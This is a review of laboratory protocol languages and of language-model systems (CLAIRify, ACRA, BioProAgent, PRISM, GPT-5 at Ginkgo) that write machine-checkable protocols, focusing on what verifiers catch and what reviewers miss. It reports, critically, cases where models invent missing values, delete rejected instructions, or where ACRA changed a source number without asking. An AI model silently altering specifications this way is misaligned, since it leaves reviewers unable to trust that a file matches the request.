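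Programming languages usually have a few simple operations that programmers combine, but long strings of simple operations make tedious prose. To produce more natural English, BioCoder includes some larger operations, such as one that prints a whole table of mixtures. It also omits a container's name when consecutive steps use the same one, as a person would. BioCoder writes out every repetition of a loop, so a step that runs ten times appears ten times in the text.

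BioCoder also makes vague words more exact. It sorts biologists' many terms for mixing into four strengths, from tapping a tube to shaking it hard on a machine. Advice such as "do not vortex!" goes into comments, which appear in the English text but could be ignored by a robot.

The evidence for BioCoder is better than for most later languages because other people used the English text it prints. Ananthanarayanan and Thies wrote 66 protocols, ranging from 12 to 225 instructions. They gave the English text of the longest, which takes about a week, to an undergraduate who had never done such work with plants. With that text as her only reference for the protocol, she got a valid result, which her supervisor judged comparable to those of earlier students who had the original description. A mentor helped her with equipment and explained the reasons for some steps. For seven protocols, an expert,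 usually the original author, compared the English text with the original and judged it complete and faithful.

This shows that people can follow the text, but a reviewer also has to notice errors, and nobody planted any to see whether the experts would find them. One result suggests they might not. A program that tracked the volume in each container found a fault in one protocol, both in versions written by biologists and in the developers' own. An optional step moved the liquid to a new tube, but the later steps still referred to the old, empty one. If the optional step were run, the robot would then add water to the empty tube and leave the liquid in the new one. Readers of the English text could easily miss this, because "add 400 µl of water" looks right when the text doesn't name the tube.

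Ananthanarayanan and Thies also asked two final-year biology students to translate written protocols into BioCoder, which tested how easily people can write in the language. They left running the programs on machines to future work, so the study could not show whether a robot's actions would match the English text.

### One protocol for people and for two kinds of robot

LabOP, the Laboratory Open Protocol language, aims to produce instructions for both. It grew out of a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA, in which more than 100 researchers at over 20 organizations had to share protocols between differently equipped laboratories. Bartley and colleagues took most of its laboratory operations from Autoprotocol and added ways to describe branches, loops and groups of wells. A LabOP author can refer to "wells A1 to D2" as a group, which would have shortened the dye file considerably.

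LabOP's software translates a protocol by simulating it step by step and describing each step in the target format. The output can be a document for a person to follow at the bench, an Autoprotocol file, or instructions for an Opentrons liquid handler. LabOP's project page also lists a web editor in which users arrange the steps visually. Bartley and colleagues consider programming directly in LabOP unrealistic for many experimental scientists, so they expect programmers to build such editors for those scientists.

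Bartley and colleagues use a harmless procedure as their worked example. Water goes into four wells of a plate, a suspension of fine silica particles goes into another four, and an instrument measures how much light each well blocks. Hundreds of laboratories had already used this procedure to calibrate their instruments. Bartley and colleagues show the version for people next to the Autoprotocol version, which makes a good case that one source can serve both people and machines. They do not report how well anyone understood either text, or how the software handles a long protocol.

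In the Opentrons version, the protocol calls for a 96-well plate, which is specific enough for a person, but the robot needs the exact brand because the dimensions differ. The software looks up which suitable plates the laboratory has and, in the published version, picks one arbitrarily. It is normally sensible to hide this choice from a reviewer, although a wrong inventory entry could send the pipette tip to the wrong height.

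Autoprotocol cannot express everything that LabOP can, so some protocols lose part of their structure in translation. Loops become long lists of repeated steps. A protocol with a branch may become several Autoprotocol files, and a person has to look at the first result and choose which file to run next. This is slower, but a person makes a decision that the original protocol would have made automatically.

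### One text for scientist and machine

BioCoder and LabOP give people a different text from the one the machine uses. Chen, Sun and colleagues claim in *Culsma* (2026) that a bench scientist can read and verify a protocol written in their formal language, and that software can check and run the same file without first translating it into another form. If the claim held, the language would suit review well, because the reviewer would approve the file that the software executes.

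The sample file on Culsma's software page declares one tube and its contents. The tube's capacity, 2,000 µL, is next to the volume of liquid in it, 1,000 µL, so a reader can see that the liquid fits. But the file also has "let" and "return" statements, semicolons and nested brackets, which come from programming. A biologist could learn to read it, but I don't think someone who has never programmed would find it plain.

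 Several stages of software also remain between the file and a device, so a reviewer would still have to trust the compiler.

Chen and colleagues offer a working implementation of Culsma as evidence. They also report that the language covers all 173 steps in their own benchmark of written protocols. This suggests that Culsma can express real procedures, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a bench scientist can verify a procedure written in it. The most useful part for a reviewer may be the short summary of the materials and containers used, which the software prints after a run.

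### Who accepts these languages in 2026

Transcriptic merged with 3Scan to form Strateos. In 2023, Strateos announced that it would concentrate on building private automated laboratories at its customers' sites, run by its LodeStar software. The announcement covers workflow design, scheduling and remote control of instruments but does not mention Autoprotocol, so it is unclear whether Strateos still accepts Autoprotocol files in 2026. The Python library is open source, so any laboratory could build on it, and LabOP can export to the format, but Autoprotocol is of little use as a standard unless some laboratory's machines run it.

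Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, opened a cloud lab to outside customers in March 2026. One of its employees co-authored LabOP, but the company's public instructions for AI agents, in *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, don't involve a protocol language. An agent requests a list of services with their prices and required inputs, chooses one, and submits an order with the customer's email address. The software returns a link to a payment page. For one service, which draws a picture in fluorescent colours for $25 a plate, the customer supplies a design and never sees a list of transfers. If a person makes the payment, they approve the service and its inputs, while the company remains responsible for the steps.

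Customers can describe their own procedure in ordinary language. According to the launch announcement by Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), an AI agent called EstiMate then assesses whether the laboratory can run it and quotes a price. This is convenient for the scientist, but it means the laboratory translates the prose into machine steps. To review that translation, the customer would need to see the steps as well as the price. Other cloud labs may work differently.

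### What GPT-5 sent to Ginkgo's laboratory

The largest published example of a model designing experiments for a cloud lab used a third kind of submission. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026), Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make a protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount by its light. After six rounds, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, against $698 for the previous best. GPT-5 was not responsible for all of the gain, because the two companies also improved the DNA and the cell extract along the way. The companies funded the work and employed its authors.

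GPT-5 wrote each design as a JSON file for one plate of 384 wells. Ginkgo's programmers had defined what such a file could contain with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against stated rules. The rules had three levels:

- For the whole plate, they covered the layout, the columns reserved for reference samples, and the number and position of the controls.
- For each mixture, they checked that the plate contained enough copies.
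- For the reagents in a mixture, they checked that the laboratory had them and that the volumes were within the permitted range.

The file contained no operations such as transfer, incubate or measure. Ginkgo's staff wrote those steps in Catalyst, the company's software for running its machines, and other code combined them with each design. If the experiment were about dyes, GPT-5 could choose how much blue, yellow and water went into each well, but not the order of pipetting, the mixing or the incubation time. Smith and colleagues chose this division so that the model would explore mixtures rather than debug machine protocols.

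The plate file is therefore not a protocol file as defined here, because the ordered steps are written elsewhere. It is closer to a form that the model fills in. This makes review easier in one respect, because the procedure stays the same while the mixtures change, and an expert can examine it once. It is also less flexible, because engineers would have to write a new form and a new Catalyst protocol for each new kind of experiment.

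### Checks before the run, and two plates that passed them

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes the Pydantic validation as a way to stop "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but cannot be carried out by robots. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) states in its announcement that every design went through this check before execution. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 generate twice as many as they needed.

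They then chose among the designs that passed. In the first three rounds, another language model, instructed to act as a senior scientist, criticized and scored them. In the next two rounds they chose at random, and the last round used a scoring guide written by human experts. The researchers could not establish that the language model's scores identified better designs, because both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced good mixtures.

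The main text of the paper does not describe a person approving each plate. Human control came mostly at the start. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty said that people set the objective and the experimental limits, and GPT-5 worked out the details within them. People also prepared and loaded the materials.

Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies, and the last three rounds used 238 plates in about two months, or roughly four a day. Someone reviewing every plate would have had to read more than 300 recipes a day, most of them similar to each other, and probably nobody would do that attentively for two months.

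Smith and colleagues report that they discovered fundamental design flaws after the run in only two of 480 plates. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a total of over 580 plates.) In one of the flawed designs, GPT-5 tried to make room for other ingredients by reducing a buffer that every well had to contain, and the wells ended up with more than the specified 20 µL. The researchers then added a rule to prevent this.

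The other flaw was a unit error. GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand. Each well on the resulting plate contained only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and produced no protein. This was a semantic error: the file was in the right format and passed the check, but it described the wrong experiment. A biologist who glanced at it would probably have asked where the other ingredients were. A reviewer could catch this kind of mistake without reading 78 recipes if the software showed a one-line summary of the ingredients on each plate.

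An error rate below 1% is impressive, but it includes only the flaws that the researchers noticed. A plate with no protein is an obvious failure, whereas a design with a slightly wrong concentration would give a slightly different amount of protein, which would look like an ordinary result in a search through thousands of mixtures.

GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries in English, explaining how it had interpreted the data and what it proposed to test next. Early entries reported that copies of the same mixture gave very different results. In response, Ginkgo's staff changed some of the stock solutions, and the copies then agreed much better. The notebook was useful to the staff, but it was a poor basis for approving a plate. BioCoder's English came directly from the code, whereas GPT-5 wrote the notebook separately from the design. No fixed rule ensured that the two matched, so an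 entry could describe a sensible experiment even if the design file listed only sugar.

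## Translating model output into XDL with a verifier loop

The GPT-5 experiment relied on spare designs to replace invalid ones, whereas a verifier loop repairs the faulty file. The verifier lists the errors, the language model uses the list to rewrite the file, and the cycle repeats until no errors remain or the software reaches a set limit. Skreta and colleagues built such a loop, CLAIRify, for XDL. Their verifier is an ordinary program with fixed rules, so it always gives the same result for the same file.

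CLAIRify used text-davinci-003, OpenAI's most capable GPT-3 model when the researchers ran their experiments in February 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so CLAIRify's success rates are out of date. The kinds of mistake that got past its verifier are still relevant, because they depend on the verifier's rules as well as on the model.

### What the model receives

*Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), a longer journal version of the work, includes the full text of a prompt that the software sends to the model. The prompt begins with a description of XDL that covers the three parts of a file, an empty outline to fill in, and the names of 28 actions. For some actions, it also lists the properties and briefly explains each. The entry for Stir lists only a vessel and a time, so a file that follows the description leaves out the stirring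 speed.

The prompt also contains a few rules of good practice, such as treating two reagents mixed before the experiment as one, as in "lime juice mixed with sugar". After the description, the user can add a list of the hardware and reagents in the laboratory. Without a list, the software assumes the robot has everything. The prompt ends with "Convert to XDL:" and the instruction in ordinary English.

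The printed prompt gives properties for only seven of the 28 actions. If the prompt is complete, the model had to guess the properties of the other 21 and rely on the verifier to identify wrong guesses.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier works through four questions:

1. Can a program parse the text as XML?
2. Is every action on the list of permitted actions?
3. Does each action have its required properties, and are its other properties permitted?
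4. Does the file declare all the vessels and reagents that the steps use, and, if the user listed the available equipment, are they on that list?

For each fault, the verifier returns a short message explaining what is wrong and where. The language model has to work out the correction, because suggesting one would require some understanding of what the instruction means, which Yoshikawa and colleagues consider beyond a rule-based program.

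The next prompt repeats the language description, the equipment list and the instruction, and adds the faulty file and its errors. Skreta and colleagues tested whether all this was necessary on ten synthesis procedures held out from the main evaluation. When they returned the file with only a sentence saying that it was wrong, the model produced no valid files. Without the file, returning the latest errors worked for three procedures, and returning all the errors so far worked for five. With both the file and its latest errors, the model succeeded on all ten. Ten procedures are too few for precise percentages, but the gap between none and ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

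The software stops after ten unsuccessful rounds and reports that it could not produce a plan. Yoshikawa and colleagues measured about 33 seconds per round for a red cabbage experiment that needed two rounds, so the user waited about a minute.

### A red cabbage file through two rounds

The example below is made up, but its errors are ones that Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, in *CLAIRify*, a poster about the system, use as illustrations. The user asks for 40 g of red cabbage solution, 10 g of baking soda and 10 seconds of stirring, and lists one available vessel, called "beaker". The model's first draft is this:

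```xml
<XDL>
  <Synthesis>
    <Hardware>
      <Vessel id="beaker1"/>
    </Hardware>
    <Reagents>
      <Reagent name="red cabbage solution"/>
      <Reagent name="baking soda"/>
    </Reagents>
    <Procedure>
      <Add vessel="beaker1" reagent="red cabbage solution" quantity="40 g"/>
      <Add vessel="beaker1" reagent="baking soda" quantity="10 g"/>
      <Stir vessel="beaker1" time="10 s"/>
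    </Procedure>
  </Synthesis>
</XDL>
```

The text is valid XML, and Add and Stir are permitted actions. But the verifier reports that the hardware part can contain only Component tags, and that "quantity" is not a permissible attribute of Add. (This version of XDL uses "amount" for masses.) The software sends these errors back with the draft, and the model changes three lines:

```xml
<Component id="beaker1"/>
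<Add vessel="beaker1" reagent="red cabbage solution" amount="40 g"/>
<Add vessel="beaker1" reagent="baking soda" amount="10 g"/>
```

Now that the verifier can interpret the hardware line, it finds another error: "beaker1" is not among the available hardware. Similarly, in an example from Skreta and colleagues, a vessel error appeared only after the model had corrected the tags. When the draft is returned a second time, the model replaces "beaker1" with "beaker" on all four lines that use it, and the third draft passes.

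All three drafts describe the same experiment, and a chemist would have understood the first. The loop only changed the names until the next program could parse the draft.

### How often the loop succeeded

Skreta and colleagues tested CLAIRify on 108 *Organic Syntheses* procedures from the benchmark data published with XDL. They used procedures of less than 1,000 characters because text-davinci-003 could handle only a limited amount of text. CLAIRify produced a valid file for 105 procedures (97%). SynthReader, the Glasgow group's rule-based translator, returned a plan for 92 (85%).

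They also wrote simple experiments with edible materials, such as boiling pasta and making a honey syrup. CLAIRify produced a valid file for all 40 (42 in the journal version). SynthReader produced none, probably because its patterns fit the style of published chemistry and these instructions were plain commands. Such commands are closer to what a person would type to a robot, so this result may matter more than the first.

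The synthesis procedures took 2.6 verifier rounds on average, and at least one used all ten. The simple experiments took 1.15 rounds on average and never more than three. The verifier found the following errors.

| Error | Synthesis procedures | Simple experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A required property is missing | 306 | 3 |
| A property is not allowed | 174 | 26 |
| Wrong tag | 120 | 40 |
| The action does not exist | 21 | none reported |
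| A vessel or reagent is not on the list | 15 | 47 |
| The text is not valid XML | 6 | none reported |

In the synthesis procedures, three-quarters of the errors concerned properties. The model rarely invented an action, but it often wrote actions incorrectly in XDL. Vessels and reagents caused more errors in the simple experiments, mainly because the researchers gave an equipment list only for those.

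The verifier counted 116 errors in the 40 files for the simple experiments, although an average of 1.15 passes per file means that only about six drafts failed. That is about 19 errors per faulty draft, presumably because one wrong name or tag set off errors on many lines. The number of errors in a log is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model misunderstood the experiment.

### What the chemists preferred

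The verifier's approval shows only that a file is well formed, so Yoshikawa and colleagues had ten chemists compare the translations. The chemists were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at the University of Toronto and ETH Zürich. For each procedure, they saw one plan from CLAIRify and one from SynthReader without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called them equal. They preferred CLAIRify's plan in 75 cases and SynthReader's in 13, and judged the plans similar in quality in the other 20.

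The comparison has weaknesses, though not enough to explain a margin of 75 to 13. The chemists labelled the first 20 procedures as a group to agree on the rules, then worked alone on about nine each, so a single person judged most of the procedures. The papers thank members of the Matter Lab, co-author Alán Aspuru-Guzik's research group, for the labelling. The plans didn't show which program wrote them, but the two programs have recognizable styles. In the printed examples, the vessel is "reactor" in SynthReader's plans and "V1" or "V2" in CLAIRify's. A chemist could also prefer one plan over the other when both were unfit to run.

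The chemists also marked missing, wrong and ambiguous items in each file. SynthReader's files had more missing actions, because SynthReader drops any sentence that matches none of its patterns. CLAIRify's files had more wrong actions. Since the chemists still preferred CLAIRify, the researchers conclude that the chemists considered a missing action more serious than a wrong or ambiguous one. The preference may have had other causes, however, such as the zero volumes in some of SynthReader's files.

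CLAIRify handled implicit actions, the steps a chemist leaves unstated, better than SynthReader. For example, "salt was added to a mixture of sugar and water" implies that someone must make the mixture first. In a similar case, SynthReader treated the whole phrase "a mixture of ...", including the quantities, as the name of one reagent, while CLAIRify gave each ingredient its own Add step.

Skreta and colleagues present CLAIRify's file for that procedure as a success, but it adds the solid before the ingredients of the mixture, reversing the original order. Another of their successes involves cooling one solution and then slowly adding a second. In the first version of the paper, the file cools the second vessel, which is still empty. The journal version correctly names the first vessel but doesn't mention the change, so the original may have been a copying mistake. Both versions omit the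 instruction to add the liquid drop by drop. These errors may not have changed the result much, and nobody ran the files. But the researchers chose these files, which are only four and six lines long, to illustrate good translation, and the verifier did not flag the errors.

### Mistakes that passed the verifier

Yoshikawa and colleagues describe several other mistakes that remained in verified files:

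- The model sometimes used a vessel again without washing it.
- Where the text said to heat at the boiling point until something turned white, the file gave the temperature as "boiling point" and the time as "until it becomes white".
- Chemists write "2 × 10 mL" for two washes of 10 mL each. The model often wrote one wash of 10 mL, sometimes one of 20 mL, and occasionally none.
- If the text asked for a wash without giving a volume, the model wrote 0 mL.
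- One procedure said to dry a solution over magnesium sulfate, a solid that takes up water. The model chose XDL's Dry action, but the chemist meant that the liquid should pass through a cartridge of the solid.

Tighter rules would catch some of these mistakes. A verifier can easily reject a temperature that is not a number, a volume of zero or a missing unit, and the researchers suggest adding a table of boiling points and a check for vessels that need cleaning. The Dry mistake is different because the action exists, its properties are complete, and its name matches the word in the source text, so catching it would require interpreting the sentence.

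### The robot run

The researchers ran three files from the simple set on the robot arm: red cabbage with baking soda, red cabbage with vinegar, and lemonade. The robot shook the lemonade instead of stirring it, because a stirrer should not touch something people may drink, but a reviewer would not have known this from the file, which called for stirring.

The journal version adds two longer experiments, one measuring how much salt, sugar and alum dissolve in water and the other growing alum crystals from a hot solution. XDL had no step for measuring cloudiness, which shows whether a solid has dissolved, so the researchers added one to the language description, and the model used it correctly. The measured solubility was 7% off the published value for salt and 11–12% off for sugar and alum. Some of the error came from the robot arm, which missed its target weight by about 8% on average when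 pouring water and 9% when pouring salt. When a reviewer approves "10 g", the beaker may therefore receive 9 g or 11 g.

The robot could do more than XDL could express, but Yoshikawa and colleagues valued the language because a user can read the file to check how the model interpreted the request.

### ACRA: from a published paper to a reaction

Published procedures are harder to translate than a one-sentence request because they often use abbreviations and refer to general methods on other pages. Cronin's group in Glasgow built ACRA (Autonomous Chemputer Reaction Agents) to turn whole papers into XDL and run the result. A 2024 preprint by Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, *Validation of the Scientific Literature via Chemputation Augmented by Large Language Models*, first described ACRA and included four reactions. The published version, *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via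 chemputation*, has six.

ACRA divides the work among four language-model agents with separate instructions. The scraping-agent, which runs on GPT-4o-mini, reads the paper and its supplementary files in pieces and collects the procedures, chemical names and measurements. It found 717 procedures in ten papers. It also handled a doctoral thesis and a set of German teaching notes.

The procedure-agent then prepares each procedure for translation. It looks up chemicals in a public database and boiling points in a table of solvents, and consults notes in which chemists explained common vague phrases. It also classed 427 of the 717 procedures as executable, 89 as general templates and 201 as incomplete. The figure of 427 is a rough estimate, because only about two-thirds of the 39 classifications that the researchers checked by hand were right. The errors came mostly from unclear references to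 chemicals or to procedures elsewhere in the text.

The XDL-agent writes the file using the XDL documentation and the five most similar procedures that already have a translation. The critique-agent checks the file against the original procedure for missing or out-of-order steps. These two agents and the procedure-agent run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The researchers also tried two open models for the XDL-agent, but neither produced valid XDL.

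### Three checks in place of one

ACRA's loop has three checks, compared with one in CLAIRify. A parser looks for syntax errors, as in CLAIRify, and also for badly defined units. The critique-agent looks for differences from the source text. Software then simulates the run on either a Chemputer or an Opentrons OT-2 and reports problems such as a temperature or stirring speed outside the machine's range. The XDL-agent receives the errors from each check and corrects the lines that caused them, for at most six rounds.

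The researchers tested this on 150 procedures from the set that CLAIRify had used. The parser accepted 149 of the final files, and 142 passed all three checks. The seven files in between would have counted as successes in CLAIRify's evaluation. (The researchers drew three samples of 50 from a set of 108, so some procedures must have appeared more than once.)

They also tested how much the reference material helped by translating 75 procedures with parts of it removed. Five procedures failed a check with all the material, eight failed without the collection of earlier translations, and 11 failed without any outside information. The difference between five and 11 looks real, but the difference between five and eight could easily be chance.

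One file that ACRA produced without the outside information is especially relevant to a reviewer because it passed all the checks but set too high a temperature for refluxing a methanol solution. Presumably the machine could reach that temperature, so the simulation did not flag it. The original text probably gave no temperature, so the critique-agent had nothing to compare it with.

Another reason for caution about the critique-agent is that it runs on the same model as the XDL-agent, so it may misread a sentence in the same way and find no discrepancy. It does catch some errors, since translations on a small benchmark of eight procedures were better with it than without it. But its approval is a model's judgement, whereas the parser's result follows from fixed rules, and combining the two results into a single "passed" hides that difference.

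### The six reactions, and where people stepped in

Four of the six reactions ran on a Chemputer and two on an OT-2, and all but one gave the intended product. For several of the reactions, ACRA had to replace an instruction that XDL could not express.

One procedure called for adjusting the acidity, but this version of XDL had no step for that, so ACRA estimated a volume to add and flagged the step as one it could not carry out precisely. A German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of its hot oil bath. The Chemputer can't lift a flask, so ACRA lowered the temperature from 65 °C to 50 °C, which serves roughly the same purpose. It translated "dropwise" as a 10-minute transfer. These are sensible choices that a chemist might also have made, but as with SynthReader's reflux temperatures, a reader can't tell from the number alone where it came from.

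The remaining reaction, which makes a sugar derivative, involved a bigger change. The paper called for extracting the product 30 times, which ACRA treated as a misprint and changed to three. The reaction then failed, with no sign that the starting material had reacted. To check whether the correction was to blame, a chemist repeated the synthesis with different equipment, closely following the printed text. That failed too, and the researchers classed the procedure as not reproducible without substantial changes. ACRA's correction was probably right, but ACRA replaced a number in the source on its own, and it took a chemist to establish that the change hadn't caused the failure.

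Before the runs, chemists also annotated five procedures to start the collection of notes on vague phrases, and the researchers supplied 62 existing pairs of procedures and XDL files as examples. ACRA can put questions to a chemist and store the answers for later. In the tests, it also added its own translations to the examples once they had passed the software checks, although nobody had run them. If one of those files contains an undetected mistake, later translations may copy it.

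### What a clean result tells a reviewer

Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin claim in their preprint that the approach is safe because "hallucinations will not be chemputable", meaning that a Chemputer cannot run what a model has made up. This is true of an invented action or an undeclared vessel, but not of an invented temperature, as the methanol file shows. The abstract of the published paper omits the claim. The Cronin Group's website still describes the simulated run as ensuring accurate translation, although the paper cautions that the checks do not guarantee a complete or accurate file.

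Once CLAIRify's verifier has passed the cabbage file, a reviewer can stop checking for misspelled actions and undeclared beakers. But the verifier would also have passed a file with the amounts swapped (10 g of cabbage solution and 40 g of soda), one that stirs before adding anything, or one without the Stir line. It would have rejected "sodium bicarbonate" in an Add step if the reagent list had "baking soda", although they are the same substance. ACRA's critique-agent compares the file with the request, so it would probably catch the swapped amounts and the missing step.

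The loop can also introduce mistakes. The most common error in CLAIRify's syntheses was a missing property, which the model can clear only by supplying a value. If the source text has none, the model has to make one up, and the verifier then accepts it. In the cooling example, the text gave a temperature but no time, and the file lists 3 minutes. The honey syrup recipe calls for stirring "while heating" without a temperature, so any temperature in that file would come from the model.

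The opposite error may cause information to be lost. Suppose the user asks for the soda to be added slowly, and the model writes `manner="slowly"` in the Add line. The verifier would reject the property, and the easiest correction is to delete it. The next draft would then pass without the instruction to add the soda slowly.

A reviewer therefore needs the original request next to the file, and should look first at values in the file that have no counterpart in the request. ACRA saves the original text, the XDL file and the ambiguities it resolved in a digital laboratory notebook, so a reviewer can look up some of these values there.

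## What automatic checks catch and what they let through

CLAIRify's verifier establishes only that a file is well formed. Other checks can establish more because they use more information. Software needs only the file and a few rules to detect a stirring time given in grams. It has to track the contents of every container from the start to tell whether a beaker holds enough liquid for the next step. It needs the limits of the particular stirrer to judge a stirring speed, and a model of the room to predict that a gripper will hit a closed lid. The hardest thing to check is whether the file describes the experiment the scientist meant. That depends on the request and on the science, and nobody has written rules that settle it.

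| Subject of the check | What the software needs besides the file | A fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Units and quantities | Rules about which unit suits which property | Stir for 10 g |
| Contents and state of containers | Rules about what each step does to a container | Take 60 mL from a beaker that holds 40 mL |
| Equipment limits | A list of the laboratory's machines and their ranges | Stir at 5,000 rpm on a stirrer that reaches 1,500 |
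| Simulated execution | A geometric model of the laboratory | Push a plate into a reader while its door is closed |
| Scientific sense | The request and knowledge of the subject | Add sugar instead of baking soda |

A check lower in the table does not include the ones above it. For example, a simulation that moves plates around a virtual room may not model liquids, so it would not catch an empty beaker.

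### Units, contents and state

*Towards autonomous biology* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Biology Protocol Language (BPL), which is designed to catch faults in units and containers. Every quantity in a BPL file has a physical unit, and every reagent has a declared physical form, such as liquid or solid. The compiler tracks each container's state through the steps and rejects the file before anything runs if a step is physically impossible. Programmers call such rules a type system, which in many programming languages stops a program from adding a number to a name.

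The following made-up XDL steps contain two harmless errors:

```xml
<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="red cabbage solution" amount="40 mL"/>
<Stir vessel="beaker" time="10 g"/>
<Transfer from_vessel="beaker" to_vessel="cup" volume="60 mL"/>
```

If the file declares the beaker, the cup and the solution, CLAIRify's verifier should pass all three lines, because it does not examine the values. The equivalent BPL file should fail twice, because 10 g is not a time and because the last step removes 60 mL from a beaker that holds only 40 mL. BPL should also reject a step that draws dry baking soda into a pipette. The program that found the empty tube in a BioCoder protocol already tracked volumes in 2010, but as a separate analysis and not as a condition for running the file.

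BPL would still accept 10 g of cabbage solution with 40 g of soda, since both are sensible masses. It also forces authors to state details they would otherwise leave out, which is a drawback when the author is a language model. Bota Biosciences (2026), the company that developed BPL, gives "resuspend in an appropriate volume" as an example of what is wrong with ordinary protocols. If a model replaces "appropriate" with a number, the compiler can confirm that it is a volume and fits in the tube, but not that it is the right volume.

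BPL-COGEN translates prose protocols into BPL. It works like CLAIRify's loop, but with the BPL compiler as a stricter verifier. Its language model has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developers trained it further for this task. On 300 papers from *Nature Protocols*, a journal of detailed laboratory methods, the system scored 95.1 for fidelity to the source protocols.

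That score is hard to interpret. Neither the paper's abstract nor Bota Biosciences' announcement explains whether people or a language model did the scoring, or how points were deducted. An average of 95.1 could mean that almost every file has a small omission, or that one file in twenty is badly wrong. The abstract gives 95.1 as the result of the whole pipeline, but the announcement calls 95.1% the "first-pass consistency" and reports 98.6% after two rounds of feedback. If the announcement is right, the first drafts were already good and the feedback added 3.5 points. The score also measures agreement with the source paper, so a faithful translation of a faulty protocol would score well.

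The developers also ran BPL files in the laboratory. One test built a set of DNA constructs for producing a fluorescent protein, and the other moved a chemical separation method from one type of liquid chromatography instrument to a faster one. Song and colleagues report that a single BPL source gave reproducible results by hand and with the help of a liquid handler. These tests can show that the route works, but two procedures chosen by the developers are not enough to show how often it fails. The company uses BPL in its own automation platform, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It has published the source code under an open licence, which lets other groups repeat the benchmark.

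### A gate for equipment limits

A BPL file can pass its compiler before anyone has chosen a machine. Checking equipment limits requires knowing the machine, because 1,500 rpm is fine on one stirrer and impossible on another. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the commands for particular devices rather than a portable protocol file, using a registry of 22 laboratory instruments and the permitted values for each. The entry for a centrifuge, for example, allows forces from 500 to 15,000 times gravity. Other rules require that a well hold more liquid than the pipette will draw from it and that a plate be sealed before it is shaken.

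In BioProAgent, a language model first drafts the experiment in prose. A second query to a model checks the draft for problems with its scientific logic, such as missing controls. The model then writes device commands, and a rule engine compares every command with the registry. A controller with fixed rules decides what happens next. If the rule engine finds a serious violation, the controller lets the model only repair the commands, and execution stays blocked until they pass.

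The main result is 95.6% physical compliance, against 21.0% for ReAct, a general method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. These percentages are average scores on 41 small experiments, not shares of compliant protocols. Each experiment starts at 1 and loses 0.2 for every serious violation and 0.05 for every warning, with a minimum of 0. An average of 0.956 is equivalent to about one serious violation in every five experiments, and 0.21 to about four in each experiment.

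ReAct is also a weak baseline for this score. Five language models given only the task in a prompt, with no rule engine, scored between 0.971 and 0.996, higher than BioProAgent. Liu and colleagues attribute these scores to the models' simple, cautious commands, and the rest of the results support this. On a measure of how well the commands matched the intended values, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.29 on its own and 0.61 inside BioProAgent. An empty file would break no rule and get a perfect compliance score of 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of whether the file does what was requested.

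ReAct had access to the same rule engine but often did not call it, which suggests that a check should be compulsory. But a compulsory check was not enough on its own. In a test on 30 files with planted violations, ReAct had to continue until the rule engine passed its commands, and it got stuck in a loop and repaired none of the files. BioProAgent repaired 90% of them, leaving no serious violations and at most three warnings. Part of its advantage is that the model works with short labels and previews instead of whole device files, which can fill its working text with thousands of irrelevant details.

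Reviewers should check the model's repairs, because a repair can satisfy the rules and still change the experiment. In one example, the model lowered a centrifuge setting from 25,000 to 15,000 times gravity to satisfy the rule. The new setting is safe for the centrifuge, but material that settles at the higher force may stay suspended at the lower one. In another, the model replaced "buffer_x", a source that did not exist, with "trough_1", which did. The rule engine will pass the file even if the trough contains water. A third repair was harmless and useful. The model had sealed a plate before adding liquid, and it swapped the steps.

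Liu and colleagues describe the chance of an unsafe command as close to zero if the registry covers all the physical limits and names in the file point to the right objects. Both conditions are demanding. Somebody has to enter each new instrument into the registry by hand, and the "trough_1" repair shows how a name can point to the wrong object. All the tests took place in simulation.

### A rehearsal in a virtual laboratory

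A command can stay within an instrument's limits and still send a robot arm into a closed lid. *PRISM* describes a system, built mainly at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, that runs each protocol in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the laboratory, before the real robots move. Language models write the experiment as structured English steps and convert them into a file for MADSci, the software that coordinates the laboratory's instruments. MADSci checks that each instrument exists, offers the requested action and has the right inputs. It then sends commands to the virtual instruments as it would to the real ones.

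The simulation stops when objects collide unexpectedly, an arm reaches for a missing plate, or a position is out of reach. It describes the fault in English, naming the objects involved, and the model revises the file. To build the twin, the researchers had to add joints and collision surfaces to manufacturers' drawings and measure where each robot stood, so this check takes much more preparation than a list of limits.

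The main test was a workflow of 18 robot actions, in which instruments fill a plate, seal it, heat and cool it to copy DNA, and measure the light it gives off. Six language models from 2025 wrote the workflow. GPT-5 made no mistakes, but the other five left out the steps that open the heating instrument and the plate reader before the plate is inserted. After one error message, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the fault wherever it occurred and passed on their second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the place that the message mentioned, failed at the next closed door, and needed three runs. Newer models may not make this mistake, but the simulation would still have the same limits.

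Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also passed every simulated check on its third run, but its file left out the step that peels the sealing film off the plate before the reader measures it. A sealed plate fits into the reader as well as an open one, so nothing collided. A researcher noticed the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and the model then added the step. In a dye experiment, the same omission would make the reader measure the colour of every well through a plastic film, and every command would still finish without an error.

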